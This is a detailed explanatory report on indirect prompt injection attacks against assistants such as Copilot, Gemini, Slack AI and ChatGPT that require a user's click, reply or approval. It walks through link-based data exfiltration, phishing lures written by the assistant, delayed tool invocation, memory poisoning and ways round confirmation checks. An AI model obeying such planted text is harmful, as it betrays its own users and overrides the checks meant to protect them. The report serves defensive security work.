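# How realistic are indirect prompt injection attacks that need the user to click?

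## What is an indirect prompt injection that waits for the user to act?

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI assistant will later read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. The targets are products like Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, which answer questions in a chat window and can often search the user's mail and files.

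Some indirect prompt injections cause harm without any help from the user. Many others cause harm only if the user accepts an assistant-written action, meaning a link, button, recommended step or proposed operation that the assistant shows them. The payload is the planted instructions or the harmful act they are meant to bring about, and the trigger is the user's click, reply or approval. Security specialists disagree about how seriously to take attacks that need the victim's cooperation.

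### Why a model takes text for orders

The large language model that writes an assistant's answers works on a single sequence of text, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and whatever the software has fetched. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, explains that when a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software joins the page's text to the request and passes both to the model. Any text an attacker has put on the page therefore becomes part of the model's input.

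Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older software flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no such fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates a command from the material it applies to. In his example, a recruiter's program scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the program to approve him. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers whom an outsider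 can talk into using them. He thinks it very possible, though not certain, that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely.

Developers use markers to tell the model which passages come from the user and which come from a web page or other tool, and they train it to give the user's text priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well these labels work. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages that differed only in their label, so that the classifiers would learn only the label's effect. Then they took a conversation that included a model's private reasoning and relabelled all of it as user text. The classifiers still scored the reasoning passages as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text, so style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that carries out multi-step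 tasks) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. These results suggest that a web page gains the user's authority by sounding like the user. The method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial assistants, so the exact figures may not carry over to a product like Copilot.

Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because whether a sentence is an order depends on what the user wants. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user asked for a summary. A filter that reads only the document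 cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The 2023 account

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake's team pointed out that an assistant that reads web pages or email takes in text from strangers, and they listed the routes an injection can take: a public page that a search returns, an email sent to the victim, a snippet that the victim copies and pastes without reading it properly, or a short injection that directs the model to a longer one elsewhere. They tested their attacks on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

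Several of the Bing Chat demonstrations already depended on the user acting. In one, the planted text asked the chatbot to convince the user that he had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify his account to claim it. Bing Chat added on its own that the offer would soon expire. In another, the chatbot drew a user posing as a journalist into conversation, got a name and later pressed him to open a link containing a code based on that name. The researchers thought a less conspicuous attack was arguably more dangerous. In that version, the malicious link appears among the suggestions for further reading, where ordinary answers also include links. The researchers played the victim themselves, so the demonstrations show that a chatbot could write the lure in 2023, but not how many people would have clicked.

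### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. In the typical case in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a user has a legitimate task, and an agent working for the user consults an outside source along the way. The attacker controls only part of that source. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this capability "resource control". It takes little skill with files or formats. A plain text file can carry an injection, as Microsoft notes, and an attacker can hide one from human readers with white letters on a white background or characters that do not print.

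The attacker cannot log in as the victim or type into the victim's chat. In *CounterSteer* (2026), which adopts the setting of two established test suites for these attacks, the attacker also cannot change the operator's instructions or run code on the provider's servers. Usually the attacker cannot see the assistant's answer either, and must write the instructions in advance and hope the victim asks a question that leads the assistant to read them.

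This matters less than it would in an ordinary break-in, because the assistant already works with the user's permissions. A successful injection may therefore reach any mail and files the user can read through the assistant.

The victim uses the product's normal interface as its makers intended, for example to ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and has not turned off any security settings. NIST observes that the person harmed is in many cases this primary user, while the attacker is a third party.

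### An invented example

Suppose that Maria works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company, and that her mail program has a built-in assistant.

1. An attacker sends Maria an email about a change in a supplier's delivery dates. Below the visible paragraph, in white on white, sit instructions meant for the assistant.
2. Maria asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, as she does every morning.
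3. The software collects the unread messages and joins their text to her request. The text loses its colour on the way, so the hidden lines reach the model as plainly as the rest.
4. The model writes an accurate summary, delivery dates included. Following the planted instructions, it then adds a closing line: Maria's account needs confirming by the end of the day. Beneath it stands a link that reads "Confirm your account".
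5. The chat window displays the link in the same style as everything above it. Nobody has lost anything yet, and if Maria closes the window the attack ends here.
6. Maria clicks. A copy of her company's sign-in page opens, on a server that belongs to the attacker.
7. She enters her user name and password, and the attacker has them.

The link in step 4 is the assistant-written action, and the click in step 6 is the trigger. The click alone does Maria little harm, since she can still notice a strange address before she types her password. In a variant, the planted instructions tell the assistant to copy something from her mailbox into the link's address, so opening the page is enough to send that data to the attacker. Researchers demonstrated this kind of exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, in 2024 against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace chat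 program.

### Where the user's act can sit

The user may act before the assistant has read anything, for example by clicking a pre-filled prompt link, a web address that opens an assistant with the link creator's prompt already entered. Microsoft (2026) found that most major assistants accept such links and called them "a practical 1-click attack vector". *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack of this type that the security company Varonis discovered on the consumer version of Copilot. The victim only had to click once, on a genuine Microsoft link. In these attacks, the attacker's words arrive in the user's own turn, which the threat model above assumes the attacker cannot write to. Microsoft accordingly lists malicious links separately from instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages.

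The user may instead click a link or button in the assistant's answer, as Maria did. Trend Micro's December 2024 article *Link Trap* explains that attackers would choose this route because it works even when the assistant cannot send email or contact other systems. Companies often assume that such an assistant cannot leak much. But the assistant only has to gather the data and put it in the link's address, and the user's browser sends it when the user clicks. The rest of the answer can be correct, with the link at the end under a harmless word like "reference".

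A reply in the chat can also be the trigger. In delayed tool invocation, the planted instructions tell the assistant to act only after the user's next message, so that the action looks like something the user requested. Chang and colleagues describe a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it at the user's request, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Any answer, positive or negative, caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, without the user clicking a link.

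The last such action is approving a proposed tool call, an operation that the assistant carries out in another system, such as sending an email or saving a memory. Many products ask for approval first. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft relies on this kind of consent where it cannot otherwise rule out harm, so the attack depends on the user approving without reading. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (June 2026) shows that approval can be a single keystroke. Cotypist, a typing aid for Apple computers, proposes the next words and inserts them when the user presses Tab. Brave's researchers planted instructions in a local document and got Cotypist to propose the user's login details. They judged the risk more manageable than with software that acts alone, since the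 user always has to press a key first.

In the central cases of an injection that waits for the user to act, the attacker's text reaches the assistant without the victim's help, and the victim then clicks a link in the assistant's answer or replies to the assistant in the chat. Pre-filled links are a useful comparison because they also need a single click but give the attacker control of the prompt itself.

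### Zero-click and one-click attacks

A zero-click attack needs no act by the victim beyond normal use of the assistant. The best-known example, described in *EchoLeak* (2025), is an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs found in January 2025. It started from an email, and the user still had to ask Copilot a question that made it read that email. The data then left through an image that the victim's software fetched automatically. This method is simple once an injection works. The model writes an image tag whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text, and the browser sends that text when it requests the image.

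A one-click attack needs one deliberate act by the victim, such as opening a link. Reprompt fits this definition, and so does SearchLeak, a 2026 Varonis finding against the business version of Copilot that the Cloud Security Alliance also published. Chat replies fit it less well. Typing "yes" is deliberate, but answering an assistant's question is also normal use. In the Einstein case, "no" would have worked equally well for the attacker, so that attack is very close to zero-click. Maria's "Confirm your account" link requires more than a one-click attack does, because the victim must click and then enter a password. The number of clicks is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to get the victim to act.

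### Likelihood and impact

Likelihood is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds from start to finish. Impact is the harm done if it succeeds. An email that makes an AI assistant end every summary with a line of advertising might work on nearly every recipient but irritate each of them for only a few seconds. An email that leads a finance director to approve a two-million-euro transfer to a stranger might succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, but that one success could cripple the company.

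Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Many injections only change the wording of an answer. David C doubts that anyone can eliminate the attack and concludes that designers should aim to reduce its likelihood or impact.

Requiring the user to act almost entirely affects how likely an attack is to succeed, rather than how much harm it does. The planted text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, the interface has to display the result, and the user has to act. Defences can stop the attack at any of these steps. If it succeeds, a stolen password is worth as much to the thief as one that leaked without a click. A small chance of success per email can also add up for the attacker. If each email had a 1 in 500 chance, an attacker who sent 10,000 could expect about 20 successes.

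## How does a link written by the assistant leak data when the user clicks it?

A web address can carry information as well as point to a page. For example, an address on a shop's website may end in "?order=48213" to specify which order to display. When someone opens the address, the browser sends this value to the server, which usually logs the request. Whoever runs the server can then read the value in the log.

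The version of Maria's case in which the link itself contains stolen data relies on this. For example, the attacker might want a sign-in code from her mailbox.

1. The planted text tells the assistant to end its summary with a link. It supplies the address of the attacker's server, with a placeholder where the code should go.
2. The model finds the code among the unread messages, or searches the mailbox for it, and puts it in place of the placeholder.
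3. The model writes the link in Markdown, a simple formatting notation in which the words to display and the address behind them are separate.
4. The chat window shows only the words, perhaps "View delivery schedule". Maria can see the address if she holds her mouse pointer over them.
5. Maria clicks, and her browser requests the page. The code goes out with the request.
6. The attacker reads the code in the server's log.

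The data leaks without Maria typing anything, and closing the page at once does not help because the request has already gone out. The page can show a real delivery schedule. Encryption does not prevent the leak, because the attacker is the recipient and can read the address. The main limit is size. Many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters, so a single link works better for leaking a password or a short email than a whole mailbox.

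Attackers don't need the click if the interface loads outside images automatically, as the previous section described. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this flaw in Bing Chat in 2023, according to his 2026 write-up *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* on Embrace The Red. Microsoft fixed it, and many other vendors, including the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, later fixed it in their own products. Links are harder to remove because people expect an assistant to provide them. In June 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that the clickable-link version of this attack had turned up in "a dozen different products already" (Willison, 2025).

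Rehberger also explains why vendors concentrate on stopping data from leaving. He uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An office assistant meets the first two conditions by default because its job is to read the user's mail. Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted text, Rehberger considers the outgoing channel the only part a vendor can realistically control.

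### The Slack AI case, August 2024

Slack sorts a company's chat messages into channels. Everyone in the company's workspace can find and read its public channels, but only a private channel's members can read it. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages and passing the matches to a language model.

The security company PromptArmor describes an attack on Slack AI from start to finish in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. In its example, an employee has saved an API key in a private channel that has no other members. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use the service, and anyone with a copy can usually use the service too.

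The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts one message in it. Other people see the channel only if they search for it. The message mentions the service that the key belongs to. It tells the model to answer with a loading error and a link for signing in again, with the key in the link's address.

Later the employee asks Slack AI for the key. The search covers everything the employee is allowed to read, including public channels the employee has never joined, so it gives the model both the employee's own note and the attacker's message. The employee then sees an error message with a link that reads "click here to reauthenticate". Signing in again is routine, and the error seems to explain why the key has not appeared. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker, who could not have opened the private channel and did not need to know what was in it.

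Slack AI normally cites the messages behind an answer. Here it cited only the employee's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results, so a suspicious employee would have had little evidence of the attack. In a second PromptArmor test, the citation led to the attacker's channel. The researchers concluded that the citations varied more or less at random, so an attacker could not rely on staying hidden.

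For the key to leak, all of the following had to be true:

1. The company used Slack AI.
2. The attacker had an account in the same workspace and could post in a public channel.
3. The victim had stored something worth stealing where Slack AI would search on the victim's behalf.
4. The victim asked a question that brought up both the secret and the attacker's message.
5. The model followed the planted text and copied the secret into the address correctly.
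6. Slack displayed the result as a working link to an outside site.
7. The victim clicked it, without noticing the address or in spite of it.

The need for an account in the workspace is the most restrictive condition, because only insiders and people who have taken over an insider's account meet it. Slack (2024) mentioned this condition in its statement, which described "very limited and specific circumstances". The need for the victim to ask a suitable question restricts the attack less. The demonstration used the name of one particular key, but the same search also returned messages about other API keys, and PromptArmor inferred that an attacker might not have to name the secret at all. Willison (2024) also treated the key as just an example, since an attacker could plant many messages to match different questions. Neither PromptArmor nor Willison estimated how often this would work.

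The attacker may also have soon no longer needed to be in the workspace. On August 14, 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to search uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. An outsider could then hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor called this route highly likely but had finished testing before the change, so it had not confirmed it. Administrators could turn file search off.

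Slack at first judged PromptArmor's evidence insufficient, but it deployed a patch on August 20, the day PromptArmor published. Slack's statement did not describe what the patch changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Slack blocked the link, narrowed the search or filtered the planted text.

### Better disguises in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Slack employee could have seen the key by holding the pointer over the link. Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, published the same month, hid the stolen data from the user. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a malicious email gets Copilot to search the victim's other mail for items such as sales figures and one-time sign-in codes. Copilot then rewrites what it finds in Unicode characters that computers process but the interface does not display, and adds them to a link. A user who inspected the address would have seen nothing unusual.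 The planted text includes a worked example of the encoding for the model to follow. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time SC Media's *‘ASCII Smuggling’ attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data* covered it.

In October 2025 the researcher Adam Logue published another attack on the same product, in which the link sat behind a diagram. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the attacker hides instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file, and the victim asks Copilot to summarise the file. The instructions make Copilot fetch the victim's recent emails instead and convert them to hexadecimal, a code that writes each character as a pair of digits or letters. The result fits into a web address and is unreadable at a glance.

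Copilot can draw diagrams with Mermaid, a tool that turns written descriptions into charts, which can contain links. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability*, gnabgib quotes Logue, who says the victim saw a simple diagram "resembling a login button", with a notice that the content could not be viewed without clicking it. The button's link contained the encoded emails, so clicking it sent them to the attacker's server. This is a stronger lure than a stray link at the end of an answer, because the victim has asked for a file's contents and appears to need the button to see them.

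After the click, the victim saw a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in screen, according to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams*. By then the emails had already leaked, whether or not the victim typed a password. Logue reported the flaw to Microsoft on August 15, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on September 26, before he published.

Logue compared his finding with an earlier flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) notes that a diagram in Cursor leaked data without a click. Whether an attack needs a click depends on what the interface loads by itself, and each new format it can display needs its own protection.

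Rehberger found the same problem in Copilot's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. The preview removed ordinary images but still loaded fonts from outside servers, and a font's address can contain data just as an image's can. At first this attack also needed the user to act, because Copilot showed the code by default and the user had to switch to the preview. Rehberger then changed the planted text to request the preview, and Copilot opened it for him. In his demonstration the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there" to Copilot, which fetched an email and sent its contents out in the font's address. He reported the flaw in October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on March 5, 2026. An attack that needs a click today may therefore soon work without one if an attacker rewrites the instructions.

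### A greeting to Gemini, 2025

The Copilot attacks depended on a file or email that reached the victim, but the security company Tenable planted its instructions in the victim's search history. Google's Gemini assistant offered a mode that tailored answers to the user's past Google searches, and Tenable found that the model did not distinguish the user's searches from ones someone else had added.

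In the attack that Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes, the victim visits a web page that the attacker controls. A script on the page sends the browser to a Google search for the text of the planted instructions, then interrupts the search after Google has logged it but before the results load. The script can repeat this several times in one visit. Gemini ignored searches that were too long, so the researchers split the instructions over several short ones. They also added many more searches, which made the attack much more reliable against people with a long search history.

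The attack continues only when the victim opens Gemini and types "Hello". Gemini answers with a "Click here" link whose address contains information it has saved about the user, which can include their name, location and past activities. Clicking the link sends that information to the attacker. Tenable's demonstration therefore requires the victim to visit the attacker's page and later click the link. The lure is also weak, because a bare "Click here" is a strange reply to a greeting. A real attacker could write something more convincing, but the instructions would still have to fit into short searches.

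Tenable reported the flaw on April 4, 2025, and Google paid a reward for it within a week. By the time Tenable published its findings on July 25, Google had withdrawn the vulnerable model and returned to an earlier version.

Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a fuller account of this and two related findings, lists defences that Gemini already had, including one that redirected links in its answers through a google.com address. It also reports that Gemini no longer handled ordinary links as it once had, yet the search mode still produced a link that sent out data. The most likely explanation is that the protection did not cover every part of the product equally, but Tenable does not discuss the discrepancy. For the third finding, the researchers did not use links. They got Gemini's browsing tool to open the attacker's address with the user's data inside it, so the user did not need to click.

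### Links that lead to a fake login page

The "Confirm your account" link in the first version of Maria's case is ordinary phishing, with the lure in the assistant's answer. Its address contains no private data and is the same for every victim.

To leak data through a link, the model must find something private and place it correctly in the address, but the theft is complete when the user clicks. A phishing link only requires the model to copy a message, so it works even if the assistant has no access to mail or files. However, the fake page must then fool the user, and a password manager, which stores passwords for particular sites, may give the trick away by not offering the password there.

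PromptArmor tried both kinds on Slack AI. In the phishing test, the user asked for the day's messages from a particular colleague, such as a manager, and the answer included a "click here to reauthenticate" link to the researchers' site. The planted message named the colleague, so an attacker could use it to target people who work with a particular executive. In this test, unlike the other, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel.

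Tenable found a way to send phishing links through Gemini Cloud Assist without an account at the victim's company. Gemini Cloud Assist explains the logs of systems that companies run on Google's cloud. A request to a public web service can leave a log entry that includes a line identifying the visitor's browser, and an attacker can write anything in that line. Tenable put instructions there and then, acting as an engineer, asked Gemini to explain the entry. The explanation contained Tenable's message and a phishing link, while the planted text was hidden in a collapsed section labeled "Additional prompt details". Tenable points out that attackers could send such requests to every public service on Google's cloud. It also suggests that Gemini could be made to put details of a company's systems into the link, but it did not demonstrate this. In response, Google stopped making links in log summaries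 clickable.

In the most recent case, from May 2026, Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso published an attack in which a web page plants a fake security warning in ChatGPT's summary of the page. Permiso had shown a similar attack in March using emails summarised by Microsoft Copilot, according to The Hacker News (2026). A web page reaches more people than an email because it does not have to get past a mail filter.

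Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes tests with the Firefox browser, which offers to send the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. Permiso added a short block of text, worded as a formatting rule for summaries, to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT summarized the project accurately, then showed a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, followed by a "Click here" link. The notice looked like the rest of the answer, and no label showed that its words came from the web page. The same text worked on a page that Permiso hosted itself, so the flaw was not specific to GitHub. Permiso stresses that Firefox was not at fault, because it only passes the page on.

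The click opens a page the attacker chose but sends out nothing from the user's chats or files. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT.

In another version of the attack, the answer contains a QR code instead of a link. Permiso considers this more dangerous because the victim opens the address on a phone, away from the desktop browser's warnings and the company's web filters. That does help the attacker, but scanning a code takes more effort than clicking, and many phones show the site's name before opening it, so the destination is less hidden than Permiso suggests.

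A third version needs no click but leaks little data. ChatGPT's interface loaded an image from the attacker's server whenever it displayed the answer, and the request revealed the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser type and the exact time. This adds almost nothing if the planted text is on the attacker's own website, since any visit there reveals much the same, but if the text is on someone else's site, the request can tell the attacker that a particular target has read it through ChatGPT.

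OpenAI marked Permiso's first report, of April 29, as not reproducible. It classified a more detailed version as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an issue that someone else had already reported. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says that The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published, and PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* says that nobody had confirmed a fix at that point. Of the cases described here, this is the only one in which no fix was out by the day the researchers published.

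### Blocking the link

Google's change to Cloud Assist shows how simple a fix can be. If the interface prints an address as plain text, the user can still copy it into a browser, but a careless click does nothing. This works however the attacker words the planted text. Microsoft's defences include this kind of protection, which it calls "deterministic" blocking, meaning that a fixed rule stops a known leak every time, whereas a classifier estimates whether a text looks malicious. However, users lose the convenience of real links, which matters little in a log summary but a great deal in an assistant that searches the web.

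Google and OpenAI have a more selective rule. According to Rehberger, their assistants display or open an address on their own only if a search engine's index lists it as public. An address that contains Maria's sign-in code is new, so the index doesn't list it and the assistant rejects it. Rehberger had not seen an equivalent check in Copilot by spring 2026, and recommended that Microsoft adopt one.

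He adds that the check stops large leaks but that an attacker can still get small amounts of data past it. For example, an attacker could publish one ordinary page for each digit and have the assistant open them in the order of a six-digit code. The check is also a weaker defence against phishing. A phishing address contains no secret and is the same for every victim, so an attacker can publish the page in advance and wait for the search engine to list it.

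## How much damage can one click or a plain "yes" do?

The links described so far send out data or lead to a fake page. A reply in the chat can do more damage because it can trigger a tool call. The attacker can then use whatever the victim has connected to the assistant, which may include a calendar, a phone's apps or the heating at home. Many of these attacks rely on delayed tool invocation, which Rehberger first used to get around a safety rule in Google's Gemini.

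### Why a one-turn rule fails

In November 2023, Google's assistant, then called Bard, could already use extensions to connect to services such as Google Flights, Google Hotels and YouTube. The Workspace Extension gave it access to the user's email and documents. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, Rehberger reports that planted text could make the assistant call several extensions at once, but never the Workspace Extension. He concluded that Google had added a rule that stopped Gemini from opening the user's private files in any turn in which it had read text from an outsider. A turn is one message from the user and the answer to it.

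The rule makes sense, because a request to summarise an email is no reason to search the user's documents. But it lapses when the user sends another message, since the user may now be asking for a document and Gemini has to allow the Workspace Extension again. The planted text is still in the conversation history, along with Gemini's own answers. If that history contains an instruction to search the user's files at the next request, the new message meets the condition and Gemini has permission to use the extension.

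Rehberger's demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker emails the victim. The planted text tells Gemini to print a certain line in its answer. According to this line, Gemini should respond to the next request by finding a document about cats in the user's files and printing it word for word.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the email, and the line becomes part of Gemini's answer.
3. The victim asks another question.
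4. Gemini finds the document about cats in the victim's Google Drive and prints it.

The attacker gained nothing from this because the document appeared only in the victim's own chat, and Google had already blocked the image-based method that could have sent it to the attacker. Rehberger called the impact limited, but expected it to be high if another way to send data out appeared or if Google added extensions that could write as well as read. When he published in 2024, Google had confirmed that it was tracking the issue but had not explained how it would respond.

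Google could have kept the rule in force for the rest of the conversation. Rehberger later recommended something similar, that every sensitive tool call should need the user's confirmation once untrusted text has entered a chat. But an email assistant reads text from strangers in almost every conversation, so it would ask for confirmation repeatedly.

### A false memory

By late 2024, Google had added a memory feature to Gemini for paying subscribers, which saved facts about the user and used them in later conversations. Gemini would not normally save a memory while it was processing an untrusted document, so Rehberger used the same delay as before. He published the result in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

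The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Most of the document is harmless text about Albert Einstein, but planted text makes Gemini add to its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no", and an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user accepts the offer, Gemini records that the user is 102 years old and believes the earth is flat. These facts remain available in every later conversation.

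The victim had some chance of noticing the attack in the demonstration, because the instruction was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory, with a link to the page where users can review saved memories. Google considered both the likelihood and the impact low. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on one person could still be significant. The false facts he planted were jokes. A false memory that a supplier had changed its bank account would be more dangerous, but he did not test anything like that, and the victim would still have to make the payment.

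### Calendar invitations that open windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair applied delayed tool invocation to everything Gemini could control. They reported their attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, about fifteen months after Rehberger first reported the technique.

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. He sends a calendar invitation with the planted text in its title, and the same method works with an email's subject line or a shared file's name. Google Calendar may not add a stranger's invitation automatically, depending on the user's settings. The researchers expect most people to keep the default setting, but they give no figures. They also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, and then a filter for unknown senders does not help.

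The attack starts when the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini has one agent that reads the calendar, another that controls devices in the home, and a central model that receives the user's request and assigns the work. Google tried to isolate the agents by letting only the central model start them and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the central model to answer the user, so the attacker's event title reaches the one model that can start every other agent. In the window attack, the title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed "thank you", "thanks", "sure" or "great", and then open the window.

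Some of the other titles were even easier to trigger. They contained instructions for Gemini to act when the user wrote any English word of more than two letters, so almost any reply would have worked. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask about meetings or emails, which many people do several times a day.

They describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes Gemini's answers within one conversation. In the tests, Gemini read out an abusive message and recommended a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter, with a link.
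- Long-term memory poisoning plants a false memory that affects later conversations. The researchers credit this to Rehberger and did not repeat it.
- Tool misuse turns an agent's own tools against the user. The calendar agent read the planted title and then deleted one of the victim's events, and in another test it added events.
- Automatic agent invocation starts a different agent. A calendar title opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights.
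- Automatic app invocation opens other programs on the victim's phone, and works only on Android. Gemini opened a web page that downloaded a file and revealed the phone's approximate location, and it joined a Zoom meeting that streamed the victim's video to the attacker.

Data theft also belongs to the last class. The researchers sent two invitations. One contained an instruction for Gemini to write a web address ending in the names of the day's events, and the other contained an instruction to open that address when the user typed "thanks". The browser then sent the titles of six meetings to a server the researchers controlled. An email version leaked the subject line of one of the victim's emails. That is far less than a whole mailbox, but a subject line can contain a sign-in code.

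The researchers tested 11 of the 14 scenarios on their own accounts and recorded them on video. Besides the memory attack, that leaves two scenarios they argue for by extension from the others: a phishing link, and a worm that would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them. Google's statement called the work "theoretical", which undersells attacks that ran against the live product. But the most alarming attacks depend on the victim's equipment. Few homes have windows that an assistant can open, and the attacker has to know about them and be nearby to profit. Lights and boilers that respond to an assistant are more common, but switching them on does little harm.

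Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences, and by June 26, 2025, it had described them in a statement for the paper. Gemini would ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, treat web addresses more strictly and use classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said all users had these defences before the researchers published.

### Saying yes to a different question

The security company SafeBreach, where Yair worked, then tested the new defences on Gemini's voice assistant. The attack in its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) starts with the notifications on an Android phone. Gemini can read these aloud, so anyone who can make one appear, whether through WhatsApp, Slack or an ordinary text message, can plant text for it to read. Drivers and others with busy hands are the most likely to use this feature, and they are not looking at the screen.

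Gemini now refused every time the planted text told it to open the window when the user replied "yes" or "thanks". But the researchers noticed that Gemini did open the window if it first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user agreed, even when the planted text had made it ask. They inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission. So the attacker needed Gemini to ask the question without the user taking it in.

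SafeBreach found two ways to get a user to approve opening a window without realising it. In the first, Gemini asks in Chinese whether to open the window, then asks in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who knows no Chinese will probably take the foreign words for a glitch and answer "yes" to the English question. The second works because Gemini's voice does not read out the text of links. The question about the window appears on the screen as a link, while the voice apologises for an error and asks whether the user is still there. The final version combined the two by hiding the Chinese question in a link. The voice assistant switches on the microphone by itself after asking a question, which makes a reply more likely.

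With this method the researchers again controlled home devices and streamed the victim's video through Zoom. Gemini now opened only addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service listed as safe, so for the Zoom attack they used a safe address that redirected the phone to a Zoom meeting. They simulated this by making the test phone treat safebreach.com as their own server. A real attacker would first need a website with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to get because Google lists a harmless site as safe after a while.

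They also got Gemini to do things they had failed to make it do in the earlier study. It saved a false name for the user, "Danny", in its long-term memory and set up a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Google ties Gemini's memory to the user's account, so SafeBreach warns that one notification on a phone could affect the same person's tablet, computer and smart speaker.

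Another attack used no tools. Gemini announced a fake message from one of the victim's real contacts, asking the victim to upload research documents to a shared folder. The attacker did not need to know any names, because Gemini followed planted instructions to take one from the victim's other notifications. The damage depends entirely on what the victim then uploads.

SafeBreach does not list the theft of emails or meeting titles among the results it reproduced, probably because Gemini's new restrictions also blocked addresses with extra values attached, which could have carried the data. If so, a simple rule about addresses stopped the data theft, while the more elaborate permission check still let an attacker open the window.

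SafeBreach reported its findings on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped these attacks. A differently worded attack might still get past a classifier. A more robust defence would be a confirmation question that the software itself writes and reads out in the user's language, because planted text could not hide or replace it.

### One click on a Copilot link

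In 2026, Varonis published three attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that start with a pre-filled prompt link. The click alone runs the attacker's prompt.

The first, Reprompt, affected the consumer version, Copilot Personal. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from a web address before fetching it, but Taler found that it covered only the first attempt. A prompt that told Copilot to do everything twice got the data out on the second attempt. The attacker's server then answered each request with a new question, so the link did not reveal what data the attacker wanted. In Taler's example, the questions covered the victim's user name, the time, the victim's location, anything else Copilot had learned about the victim and a summary of the last conversation. Copilot could also summarise the files the victim had opened that day. The theft continued after the victim closed the tab.

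An attacker could take data this way only if Copilot can read it, although Taler claims that there is no limit to the amount or type. The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected. According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported the flaw on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026, about four and a half months later.

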